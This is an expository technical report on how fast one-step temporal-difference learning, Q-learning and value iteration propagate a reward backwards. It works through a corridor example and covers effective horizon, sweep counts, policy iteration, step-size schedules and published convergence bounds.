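# Speed of backward value propagation under one-step temporal-difference learning

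## What a one-step update does and what a value function's horizon is

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward. The methods estimate how much reward will follow from each situation and correct each estimate by comparing it with a later one. One-step temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for a situation using only the next reward and the estimate for the next situation. A reward at the end of a long sequence therefore first changes the estimate for the situation just before it, then the estimate for the one before that, and so on back towards the start.

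Someone with a finished training run may want to know how many steps before a reward (or a disaster) the value function's estimates begin to reflect it. This number can be estimated from the run's settings, but the true number is smaller if training stopped well before the estimates reached the range those settings allow.

### A corridor with one reward

A program, called the agent, starts at one end of a corridor of twenty cells and moves one cell towards the exit at the other end at each step. The cell it occupies is the state, and the move it makes is the action. Every move gives a reward of 0 except the last, which takes the agent out through the exit and gives a reward of 1. That ends the episode, which is one complete run from start to exit, and the next episode begins back at the start. The cells are numbered by their distance from the rewarded move, so cell 0 is beside the exit and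 cell 19 is the start.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For now the policy is simply to walk towards the exit. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value. (Many textbooks count the next reward as one step away and write γ^(k−1), which changes only the labelling.) A value function estimates the discounted reward that will follow each state or state-action pair. The true value is the average return under the policy. In the corridor, the true value of cell k is γ^k. With γ = 0.9, this is 1 at cell 0, 0.9 at cell 1, about 0.35 at cell 10 and about 0.14 at the start.

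The general form of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) defines it by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the expected rewards, and γ. "Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, and everything below relies on this assumption.

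### The update rules

True values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ]

Here π is the policy, s the present state, r the next reward and s′ the next state, and E denotes an average over everything that might happen in that one step. In the corridor, the equation reduces to γ^k = γ · γ^(k−1). It relates only neighbouring states, but when γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies it everywhere, and those values are correct at every distance from the reward. This is why one-step learning can produce long-range predictions by repeating local corrections often enough.

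The simplest learning rule, TD(0), turns the equation into an instruction to carry out after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The target is r + γV(s′), and the bracketed term is the TD error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The step size α is the fraction of that gap that one update removes. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out that the target is an estimate both because it uses one sampled step where the Bellman equation has an average and because it uses the current V(s′) where the equation has the true value.

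In this example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero. In the first episode, the estimates for cells 19 to 1 don't change, because each step from those cells gives no reward and leads to a cell with an estimate of zero. At cell 0 the target is 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the step out of cell 1 leads to cell 0, whose estimate is now 0.5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for cell 1 rises halfway to it, to 0.225. Three episodes give the following estimates.

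| Cell | True value | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Cell 10's estimate is still zero and its true value is about 0.35, so its value error, the gap between the two, is as large as it was before training. Its TD error is exactly zero because its neighbour's estimate is also zero. A run can therefore have tiny TD errors almost everywhere while most of its values are wrong.

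Q-learning applies the same idea to pairs of state and action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, so the rule estimates the value of acting as well as possible from the next step on, even while the agent makes random moves to explore. Suppose the corridor also allows a step backwards. After the first episode, going forward from cell 0 has an estimate of 0.5, and every other state-action pair in the corridor still has an estimate of zero. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate then has a reason to go forward in cell 0 but not in cell 1, because the reward has not yet affected the estimates there.

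### Bootstrapping and the alternative to it

Both rules bootstrap, meaning they use one learned estimate as part of the target for another. A Monte Carlo target is the discounted sum of the rewards actually collected to the end of the episode, and uses no learned estimate.

*Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home, in which the reward is elapsed minutes and γ is 1. When the driver leaves the highway, he expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects the rest of the drive to take another 10. He gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. The one-step target for the highway exit is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, which is available once he is behind the truck. The Monte Carlo target is 23 minutes, which isn't known until he gets home. With a step size of one half, the one-step target moves the estimate from 15 to 17.5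 minutes, and the Monte Carlo target moves it to 19.

In the corridor, a single episode with Monte Carlo targets and α = 0.5 moves the estimates for all twenty cells, including the start, halfway to their true values. TD(0) needs twenty episodes before the estimate at the start changes at all.

One reason to bootstrap is to reduce noise. The full return is an unbiased target, as van Seijen and colleagues note, but its variance is typically very high because it depends on every chance event in the rest of the episode. Richard Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into a position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A Monte Carlo target marks the new position as a win, while a one-step target marks it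 as probably lost, which is the better conclusion. This advantage depends on already having a good estimate for the familiar position. If that estimate has not yet been learned, the one-step update passes back a value that contains no useful information.

Sutton's experiment used a random walk over five states with an exit at either end, and the task was to predict the probability of leaving on the right. He compared methods ranging from TD(0) to learning from final outcomes, on 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, TD(0) had the lowest error. When he presented each set only once, a method between the two extremes did best. Sutton's explanation was that TD(0) is slow to pass predictions back along a sequence, because the change moves only one step further at each presentation. The walks were very short, so this is a small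 demonstration, but it shows that the slowness increases error only when the training data is repeated too few times.

### Three things called a horizon

People use "horizon" to mean the length of the task, the distance over which the discount factor lets rewards matter, or the distance over which training has produced informed estimates. In the corridor after three episodes, these are 20 steps, 10 steps and 1 step, respectively.

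The problem sets the length of the task, so an episode in the corridor lasts twenty steps whatever the learning method. A designer may also impose a length by asking the agent to maximise reward over the next h steps and ignore the rest. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call this the finite-horizon model and contrast it with the discounted model. In their example, an agent chooses among three paths. Over five steps the paths yield 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With discounted reward over an infinite horizon at γ = 0.9, they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. A five-step limit and a discount factor of 0.9 are different objectives, and the best action in a given state can differ between them.

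The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ). This is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 per step, discounted forever, is worth as much as that many undiscounted steps. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps, 0.99 gives 100 and 0.999 gives 1,000. Rewards at or beyond this distance still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its undiscounted value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, that is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 steps to cover half the weight and 459 to cover 99% of it. A strict cutoff requires a different method, and *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes learning a separate value function for each number of steps ahead.

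*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) uses "effective horizon" in an unrelated sense, for a crossing time, which is roughly how long paths from two different states take to meet. This time bounds the error when TD estimates the difference in value between the two states. Unless otherwise qualified, the term means 1/(1−γ).

Whether the effective horizon reflects an agent's aims depends on why its designers chose γ. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, lists three readings. The agent may actually value later rewards less. Or the episode may end with probability 1−γ at each step, in which case 1/(1−γ) is the expected number of steps left. Or γ may be a device for reducing variance during learning, which Jensen thinks fits best with the common practice of evaluating trained agents without discounting. On that last reading,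 the designers chose a γ of 0.99 to make training work better and would have liked the agent to look further ahead.

Reach is the greatest number of steps before a reward at which training has brought the estimated value to a stated share of that reward's true effect. This report sets that threshold at one half throughout. In the table above, reach is 1 after three episodes, because cell 1 has just reached 50% and cell 2 is at 12.5%. The threshold is a convention, and at one eighth the reach would be 2.

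Reach compares an estimate with the discounted effect of the reward, so the discount divides out, and reach can exceed the effective horizon. A fully trained corridor has a reach of 19 at γ = 0.9, although at that distance the reward adds only 0.14 to the value. One needs the effective horizon to judge how much a distant reward should count, and reach to judge whether it counts yet. The definition also has to require that an estimate reflects the reward because of training on that reward. If every estimate had started at 0.5, cell 6, whose true value is 0.53, would have looked nearly perfect before the first episode. Each estimate should therefore be compared with the one the same training would have produced without the reward.

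Reach can also differ between rewards within a single value function. Jensen trained a TD agent on a small grid with a reward of 50 at the goal and a penalty of 100 at a cliff. Early in training, the value estimates already reflected the cliff's penalty but not the goal's location. Late in training, they were good near the agent's usual route but still wrong in distant states that it rarely or never visited. A single figure for reach therefore summarizes the states the agent passes through.

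### Where the methods came from

Richard Bellman and others developed dynamic programming in the 1950s to compute optimal decisions when the whole problem is known in advance. It rests on what Bellman called the principle of optimality, which is that any tail segment of an optimal policy must be optimal for the problem that remains at that point (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). One can therefore work backwards from the end. Value iteration does this with repeated backups. A backup recalculates a state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that follow, taking the best available action. A sweep is one backup of every state.

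Methods for learning from experience developed separately. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, and Sutton credits it as the earliest use of a temporal-difference method. Sutton's 1988 paper separated the idea from the larger systems that contained it. It also gave the first proof that such a method arrives at the correct predictions, for TD(0) on sequences that always terminate and with a small enough step size.

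Christopher Watkins joined the two lines. In *Turing Award 2025*, a web page of reminiscences, he recalls reading a paper by Sutton and his colleagues on a flight home in 1987, then finding a 1962 book on dynamic programming, co-written by Bellman, in his company's library. The book assumed complete knowledge of the problem. Watkins asked what an agent inside the problem could do, seeing one state at a time, and his simplest answer was one-step Q-learning. His Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), presented the method with a sketch of a convergence proof, which he and Peter Dayan completed in 1992. The same web page shows Q-learning halfway through learning a grid of 500 by 500 cells. Value is spreading slowly outwards from the target, and the agent still has no effective policy in large areas.

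Many limits act at once in that run, and they are easier to count one at a time. The first is the discount factor, which determines how many full sweeps are needed when every backup is exact. Sampled episodes add the step size and then the noise in the samples. Target networks, which are delayed copies of the value function used to compute targets, add a further delay, while a better order of updates can recover much of the lost time. Neural networks come last because they can spread both value and errors to states that no backup has updated.

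## Counting the sweeps a discount factor requires

Sometimes the designers of an agent know every transition probability and reward in advance. A backup can then average exactly over the possible next states instead of relying on one sampled step, and it can replace the old estimate outright. Value iteration repeats such backups in full sweeps. From a starting estimate V₀, sweep k computes for every state

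V_k(s) = max over a of E[ r + γV_{k−1}(s′) ]

where all the values on the right come from the previous sweep. This is the most favourable setting for one-step backups, because there is no sampling noise, so it shows how much of the delay comes from the one-step rule itself.

### What k sweeps contain

Suppose every estimate starts at zero. After one sweep, each state's value is the best immediate reward available there. After two, it is the best total of an immediate reward and a discounted second one. By induction, after k sweeps it is the best return obtainable in k steps. If V_{k−1} is the best return obtainable in k−1 steps, the next sweep picks the action that maximises the immediate reward plus γ times the best (k−1)-step return from wherever the action leads, which gives the best k-step return. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*,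 likewise describe Bellman's method as solving the problem for a one-stage horizon, then a two-stage horizon, and so on.

Stopping after k sweeps therefore gives the exact solution to a different problem, one that ends after k steps. The next reward counts as 0 steps away, so V_k covers the rewards r₀ to r_{k−1}, and a reward k or more steps away has no effect on it at all. If no reward exceeds Rmax in size, the missing part is at most

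γ^k Rmax + γ^(k+1) Rmax + … = γ^k Rmax/(1−γ)

A single state that loops to itself with a reward of 1 at every step attains this bound. Its true value is 1/(1−γ) and its estimate after k sweeps is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ), so the shortfall is exactly γ^k/(1−γ).

A nonzero starting estimate acts as a final reward. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, write V_k, the value after k sweeps, as the best return over k steps plus γ^k times the starting estimate of the final state. With γ = 0.99, the value after 100 sweeps still includes 37% of that starting estimate.

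### The contraction and the count

The same rate holds from any starting point, because each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ. The proof takes a few lines. Write TV for the result of applying one sweep to V. Take any two sets of estimates, U and W, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. Fix a state s, and let a be the action that attains the maximum in TU(s). Action a is also available when computing TW(s), though it may not be the best choice there, so

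TU(s) = E[ r + γU(s′) ] and TW(s) ≥ E[ r + γW(s′) ], both under action a.

Subtracting cancels the reward and leaves TU(s) − TW(s) ≤ γE[ U(s′) − W(s′) ] ≤ γd. The same bound holds with U and W exchanged, so after the sweep the two sets of values differ by at most γd at every state. The true optimal values V* satisfy TV* = V*, so setting W = V* shows that k sweeps leave at most γ^k of the initial error.

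Bringing the error down to a fraction ε of where it started therefore takes at most

k = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

sweeps, rounded up. The last column below uses an absolute standard instead, for rewards between 0 and 1 and estimates that start at zero.

| γ | Effective horizon | Sweeps to 50% of initial error | Sweeps to 10% | Sweeps to 1% | Sweeps to an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
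| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 45 | 90 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

When γ is near 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1−γ, so reducing the error to 1% takes about 4.6 effective horizons of sweeps. The 69 and 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99 match the step counts given earlier for half and 99% of the discounted weight, because k sweeps cover exactly the first k steps.

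The 1% column can be misleading at high γ. With γ = 0.999 and rewards up to 1, the initial error may be as large as 1,000, and 1% of that is 10 units of reward. Requiring a fixed absolute error instead adds ln(1/(1−γ)) to the numerator, and the same term appears in the iteration bound that Littman and colleagues derive.

### When compute is the tighter limit

In the corridor, cell 0 has its exact value after one sweep, cell 1 after two, and cell 19, the starting cell, after twenty. The number of sweeps equals the number of moves to the exit, whatever the value of γ. At γ = 0.999, the table gives 4,603 sweeps for a 1% error, but the corridor's values are all exact after twenty. The table's figure is guaranteed to be enough even in the worst case, in which rewards keep arriving forever. If every episode ends within L steps, L sweeps are always enough for exact values.

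Let D = ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), where ε is now the smallest discount weight that matters. Compute limits the estimates' horizon more tightly than discounting does only when the number of completed sweeps, k, is less than D. The estimates then omit rewards between k and D steps away, even though those rewards carry weight under the designers' objective. When k is greater than D, the discount factor is the tighter limit, and further sweeps change little. If the task is shorter than both k and D, its length sets the horizon.

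Suppose the corridor had 5,000 cells and training stopped after 500 sweeps. The reach would be 499 at any γ. With γ = 0.999, a reward 500 steps away should have a weight of 0.61, but the estimate gives it none, so more compute would make the value function reflect noticeably more distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, the weight should be only about 10⁻²³, so more compute would make no practical difference.

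ε has to be chosen relative to the size of the rewards. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that is 459 steps away still lowers the true value by about 10, which could outweigh everything nearby if ordinary rewards are around 1. A penalty a thousand times larger than ordinary rewards adds about 690 steps to D. When the concern is a rare disaster, compute is therefore likely to be the binding limit more often than the 1% column suggests.

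### Right actions from wrong values

A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it depends only on how the actions rank. If every state's estimate is within e of its true value, each action's estimated value is within γe of its true value, and the greedy choice is certain to be correct once the best action's true value exceeds the second best's by more than 2γe. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold reduction in that gap adds about 230 sweeps to the number needed to guarantee the correct choice. The policy can therefore become correct long before the values do if the gap is wide, or long after they are nearly correct if it is narrow.

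Feinberg and He give an example with one decision. The agent can take a reward of 2 now and nothing afterwards, or 1 now and 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.9 the steady stream is worth 10. The greedy policy under value iteration selects the stream from the third sweep, when its estimated value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy is then optimal, although the estimate is still too low by a factor of nearly four. The number of sweeps needed can rise or fall as γ increases. For γ up to 0.5, taking the 2 is optimal and the greedy policy is right at the first sweep. Just above 0.5 the stream is slightly better, and the number of sweeps needed to select it grows without limit as γ approaches 0.5 from above.

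The stream's first few rewards are enough to give it the higher estimated value early on. If an action's only advantage is a reward k or more steps away, k sweeps are too few to carry that advantage back to the action's estimated value, however large the reward is.

Littman and colleagues constructed a three-state family in which the delay exceeds the effective horizon. The agent minimises discounted cost and chooses between two actions. The first costs nothing at first and then 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of γ/(1−γ). The second costs γ²/(1−γ) immediately and nothing afterwards, which is slightly less. Starting from zero values, value iteration counts the full cost of the second action immediately but adds the future costs of the first only gradually. It therefore keeps choosing the first action until γ^k falls to about 1−γ, where k is the number of sweeps. This takes around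 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999, and the number grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) times log(1/(1−γ)). Until then, the agent short-sightedly avoids an upfront cost in favour of a larger one spread over the future, though the difference is less than one unit in total.

The delay can be far longer even at a modest discount factor. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives an example in which the best action leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step forever. The other action gives a single immediate reward, which is smaller than the discounted value of that stream by a fraction e^(−M). Value iteration keeps choosing the other action for more than M/ln(1/γ) sweeps. Since M can be any number, the delay has no upper bound, even with only three states and a fixed γ.

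An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of the rewards' size or precision. This example shows that value iteration is not strongly polynomial for finding an exactly optimal policy. Policy iteration is strongly polynomial when γ is fixed.

The failure matters little in practice. With γ = 0.5 and M = 100, value iteration needs more than 144 sweeps, but choosing the rival loses only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a unit. Feinberg and He showed that the difficulty disappears for anyone content with a policy within ε of the best. Starting from zero, value iteration finds one within

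ln( S / (ε(1−γ)) ) / ln(1/γ)

sweeps, rounded up, where S is the difference between the highest and lowest best-immediate-reward across states. In their version of the example S is 1, so for ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.5 the limit is 18 sweeps whatever M is. For a trained agent, this bound is more informative than the exact-optimality results, because it ignores errors too small to affect anything.

### What is faster than γ per sweep

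Policy iteration repeatedly computes the exact values of the current policy, by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state, and then switches to the policy that is greedy for those values. A reward at any distance along the current policy's path enters the values in a single iteration. Littman and colleagues note that, from the same start, policy iteration never needs more iterations than value iteration.

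Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that policy iteration typically takes 5 to 10 iterations whatever the discount factor. He also compared it with value iteration on the Brock–Mirman growth model, in which a planner divides output between consumption and investment. With γ = 0.96 and 1,000 states, value iteration took 567 sweeps and 30.55 seconds, and policy iteration took 11 iterations and 0.76 seconds. Value iteration needed that many sweeps because the tolerance was a strict 10⁻¹⁰; reaching a 1% error would have taken at most 113. As the formula predicts, the sweep count did not depend on the size of the problem. Value iteration took 567 sweeps with 10, 200 and 500 capital levels, while policy iteration took 7, 10 and 11 iterations.

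The corridor shows that policy iteration can be slow too. Suppose the agent can step backwards and the initial policy always does. The first evaluation gives every cell a value of zero, and the first improvement changes the action only in cell 0. The next changes cell 1, and so on for twenty improvements. If the initial policy moves at random, every cell has some chance of reaching the exit, the values rise steadily towards the exit, and one improvement makes the policy right everywhere. The advantage of policy iteration over long distances therefore depends on starting with a policy that reaches the reward at least occasionally.

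Policy iteration's worst-case guarantees are also much weaker than its usual performance. In *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, Scherrer (2018) proved that the standard version needs at most (m−n) · ⌈1/(1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ))⌉ iterations for n states and m state-action pairs. For 1,000 states with two actions each and γ = 0.99, the bound is 461,000 iterations. He also cites constructed problems in which the number of iterations grows exponentially with the number of states when γ is very close to 1. Loff and Skomra (2026) offer an explanation for this gap in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*. They showed that when small random changes are added to the payoffs of deterministic two-player games, suitable versions of both methods finish in polynomial time with high probability. The worst cases in such games therefore seem to depend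 on finely balanced payoffs, much like the near-tie in Feinberg and Huang's example.

Anchored value iteration, which Lee and Ryu (2023) introduced in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, still uses sweeps but averages each new set of values with the starting estimate, giving the starting estimate less weight as the sweeps go on. This improves the guarantee on the Bellman error, the largest gap at any state between the estimate and its exact one-step target. When γ is close to 1, the guaranteed bound on this error after k sweeps falls roughly as 1/k, while the standard bound for plain value iteration barely improves.

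This does not improve reach, as a small calculation shows. In the corridor with γ = 1, three plain sweeps give cells 0, 1 and 2 their true value of 1 and leave cell 3 at zero, so the Bellman error is 1. Three anchored sweeps give the same cells 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Anchoring spreads the one large inconsistency over several cells, so each cell differs from its target by only 0.25, but all three values are further from the true value and the reach is 1 instead of 2. Lee and Ryu state that their method does not improve on value iteration in distance from the true values.

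Goyal and Grand-Clement (2019), in *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration*, reduced value error in fewer sweeps by adding momentum, which pushes each update further in the direction of the last one. For evaluating a fixed policy, they proved that the number of sweeps grows as 1/√(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, their long-run rate implies about 63 sweeps for a hundredfold reduction in error, compared with 459 without momentum. The proof requires a reversible process, one whose long-run behaviour looks the same run forwards or backwards, such as a random walk on a network. A walk in one direction is not reversible, and they show that the method may diverge when the states form a one-way cycle. For finding an optimal policy, they report speed-ups of up to ten times in experiments but give no guarantee.

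Plain value iteration converges faster on some problems because the starting state soon stops mattering. Feinberg and He measure this with a coefficient c, the largest share of next-state probability that does not overlap between any two state-action pairs. Their bound applies to the span of the value changes in a sweep, which is the highest change minus the lowest. Each sweep multiplies this span by at most γc. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, seven sweeps bring it below 1% of its initial size. The span ignores any error common to all states, which can still take hundreds of sweeps to disappear but does not affect the ranking of actions.

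Later work relaxes the demanding condition on c. *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (2024) derives a rate faster than γ when the unique optimal policy keeps returning to every state without a fixed period. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, require only that this policy eventually settle into a single set of recurring states. Their rate is γ times ι^(1/n²), where n is the number of states and ι is a number below 1 that depends on the problem. For 100 states and ι = 0.5, the extra factor is 0.99993, so the guaranteed rate is barely faster than γ. In their experiments on one problem with nine states and another with ten, however, the span of the error kept shrinking by a steady factor clearly below 1, even at γ = 0.999.

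Fast mixing helps little when long foresight matters most. It speeds up learning because an action's effects soon fade, leaving little long-range difference between actions to learn. If an early action leads irreversibly to a disaster or a prize, its effects do not fade. When actions lead deterministically to different states, c = 1 and Feinberg and He's bound does not improve on γ.

The lower bounds come from problems of this kind. Goyal and Grand-Clement constructed a family in which no method in a broad class converges faster than value iteration while the number of iterations is below the number of states. The class contains every method that builds its next estimate from the starting values and a weighted combination of the gaps found so far, including momentum and anchoring. The review *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) notes that plain value iteration attains the best worst-case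 rate here, whereas momentum methods attain it in ordinary smooth optimisation.

Lee and Ryu's lower bound uses essentially the same corridor. One state gives a reward of 1, and each of the others leads one step closer to it. If all values start at zero, the state k steps before the reward still has a value of zero after k rounds of any method in this class, because each round of backups passes information across only one transition. Policy iteration avoids this restriction by solving for all the states together, and updating states one at a time in a well-chosen order can carry a value down the whole corridor in a single sweep. Solving for all the states exactly requires the transition probabilities, which an agent learning from experience usually does not have.

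## How far a reward travels per episode when learning from samples

One episode of TD(0) in the corridor resembles one sweep of value iteration. The agent passes through every cell once on its way to the exit and updates each cell before the next one, so each target uses the next cell's estimate from the previous episode. Unlike a sweep, an episode moves each estimate only a fraction α of the way to its target.

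### A constant step size

Let the corridor be as long as necessary, with all estimates starting at zero and a reward of 1 for the final move. Write V_n(k) for the estimate of cell k after n episodes. For every cell except cell 0, the update is

V_n(k) = (1−α)V_{n−1}(k) + αγV_{n−1}(k−1)

At cell 0 the target is the reward itself, so V_n(0) = (1−α)V_{n−1}(0) + α. Dividing each estimate by its true value, γ^k, gives the share of the true value that cell k has reached, S_n(k), and γ drops out:

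S_n(k) = (1−α)S_{n−1}(k) + αS_{n−1}(k−1), with S(−1) = 1

The probability of at least k+1 heads in n tosses of a biased coin follows the same rule. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability α, and consider the last toss. If it is tails, the first n−1 tosses must already contain k+1 heads. If it is heads, k are enough. The starting conditions also match, so

V_n(k) = γ^k × P(at least k+1 heads in n tosses)

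With α = 0.5 and n = 3, the formula gives the shares in the earlier table of three episodes. If the final reward is random, replacing 1 with the mean reward gives the average estimate over many runs. If the starting estimates aren't zero, what remains of them is added to the result, but the reward's share doesn't change.

n tosses give αn heads on average, so the estimates are at least half their correct values up to about αn moves from the exit. This distance grows by about α cells per episode, whatever the discount factor. With α = 0.1, the estimate for cell 99, which is 100 moves from the exit, changes as follows.

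| Episodes | Reach | Cell 99's share of its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 49 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 800 | 79 | 1.3% |
| 900 | 89 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,100 | 109 | 85% |
| 1,200 | 119 | 98% |

The estimate first changes at episode 100, because a change requires 100 heads in 100 tosses. This change is so small that an ordinary 32-bit number would store it as zero. For the next 700 episodes the estimate stays below or near 1% of its true value, and then it moves almost all the way to that value in about 400 episodes. At any moment, most cells are either nearly right or nearly unchanged, and the zone between them widens only with the square root of the number of episodes.

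The fraction of the true value an agent must learn before it acts correctly depends on the value of the alternative. If the alternative to walking forward has an estimate of exactly zero, any positive estimate makes forward the greedy choice, so with enough numerical precision the agent could act correctly in cell 99 from episode 100. If the alternative is worth 1% of the distant reward's value from that cell, the choice changes shortly before episode 800. The threshold of one half is near the middle of the estimate's rapid rise, so a different threshold would be reached only one or two hundred episodes earlier or later.

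In this corridor, n episodes carry a reward back about as far as αn sweeps, so the earlier comparison between completed sweeps and D, the distance at which the discount weight becomes negligible, applies with αn in place of the number of sweeps. At γ = 0.99 and a 1% cutoff, D is 459 steps, so the discount factor becomes the tighter limit only after about 4,590 episodes at α = 0.1, or about 459,000 at α = 0.001.

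### Averaging all the targets

In the corridor, the reward travels fastest with α = 1, moving back a full cell per episode. Designers use smaller steps because real targets are noisy. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a method for long-delayed rewards, shows that if successive targets are independent, with a fixed mean and variance σ², the variance of an estimate with a constant step size settles at σ²α/(2−α). This is a third of the target's variance at α = 0.5 and about a twentieth at α = 0.1. For small α, halving the typical size of the fluctuations requires about a quarter of the step size, so the reward takes about four times as many episodes to travel the same distance.

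A step size of 1/n in the nth episode seems to avoid this compromise. It makes each estimate the plain average of all its targets so far, and with a fixed target distribution the variance falls to σ²/n and keeps falling. The coin argument still works, except that the coin now changes from toss to toss:

V_n(k) = γ^k × P(at least k+1 heads in n tosses, with chances 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/n)

The average number of heads is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. Because the logarithm grows slowly, each further cell takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as many episodes as the one before. For large k, cell k reaches half its value after roughly 0.4 × e^(k+1) episodes.

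| Cell | Moves to the exit | Episodes to half value, α = 0.1 | Episodes to half value, step size 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 47 | 57 |
| 9 | 10 | 97 | about 8,700 |
| 19 | 20 | 197 | about 190 million |
| 99 | 100 | 997 | about 10⁴³ |

Averaging is faster for the first few cells but impractically slow beyond about ten, because it gives old targets the same weight as new ones. Cell 1's first target is 0 and every later one is γ, so after n episodes its estimate is γ(1 − 1/n), which is soon close to γ. Cell 2's first two targets are 0, and its later ones depend on cell 1's estimate, which is still converging. Cells further back collect thousands of uninformative targets before the first useful one, and by then their step size is too small to correct the estimate quickly.

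For any schedule of step sizes fixed in advance, the average number of heads is the sum of the step sizes, and the median is within 1 of that sum. Reach is therefore about the sum of the step sizes so far, minus one. Over 10,000 episodes, a constant step size of 0.1 gives a reach of 999, and a straight-line decay from 0.1 to zero gives about 499. Step sizes of 1/n^0.6 give about 97, and step sizes of 1/n give 9. Adding up the step sizes logged during a run on a problem like this one could give a first estimate of reach.

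The same contrast appears in worst-case bounds for Q-learning. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that the convergence time is exponential in the effective horizon for step sizes of 1/n, but polynomial for step sizes that shrink somewhat more slowly.

The exponential growth also depends on how early the step size starts to decay. With a step size of 100/(100+n), which stays near 1 for the first few dozen episodes, a distance of 100 moves takes about 170 episodes. A distance of 1,000 moves still takes about 2 million, because by then the sum of the step sizes is again growing only logarithmically.

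### Where "exponentially slow" is true

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias, the error from using estimates that have not yet been learned, grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem assumes that all action values start at zero and the only reward comes at the end. The first change to the value of the state-action pair i steps before the last one is then α^(i+1) times the reward. With γ = 1, the corridor formula gives the same value for the first episode in which cell i has a nonzero estimate.

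The theorem gives the size of the first change to a value, not the time needed to correct it. In the corridor, these are very different. At α = 0.1, cell 99's first change is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its true value, yet the estimate is 91 times as large after the next episode and reaches half the true value by episode 997. Doubling the distance squares the first change, as a fraction of the true value, but only doubles the number of episodes to half value. With steps of 1/n, the first change to cell k is 1/(k+1)! of its true value, and the number of episodes to half value grows exponentially with k.

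The *RUDDER* paper acknowledges part of this distinction, citing an earlier result by Beleznay, Grobler and Szepesvári that Q-learning with 1/n steps is exponentially slow, and that with a fixed step size on one repeated path it takes only "superquadratic" time. The corridor count is of a similar order, since bringing the start of a path of length L to half its value takes about L/α episodes of L updates each, or L²/α updates. The paper sets the repeated-path case aside to focus on agents that follow random sequences of states, because of either a random environment or exploration.

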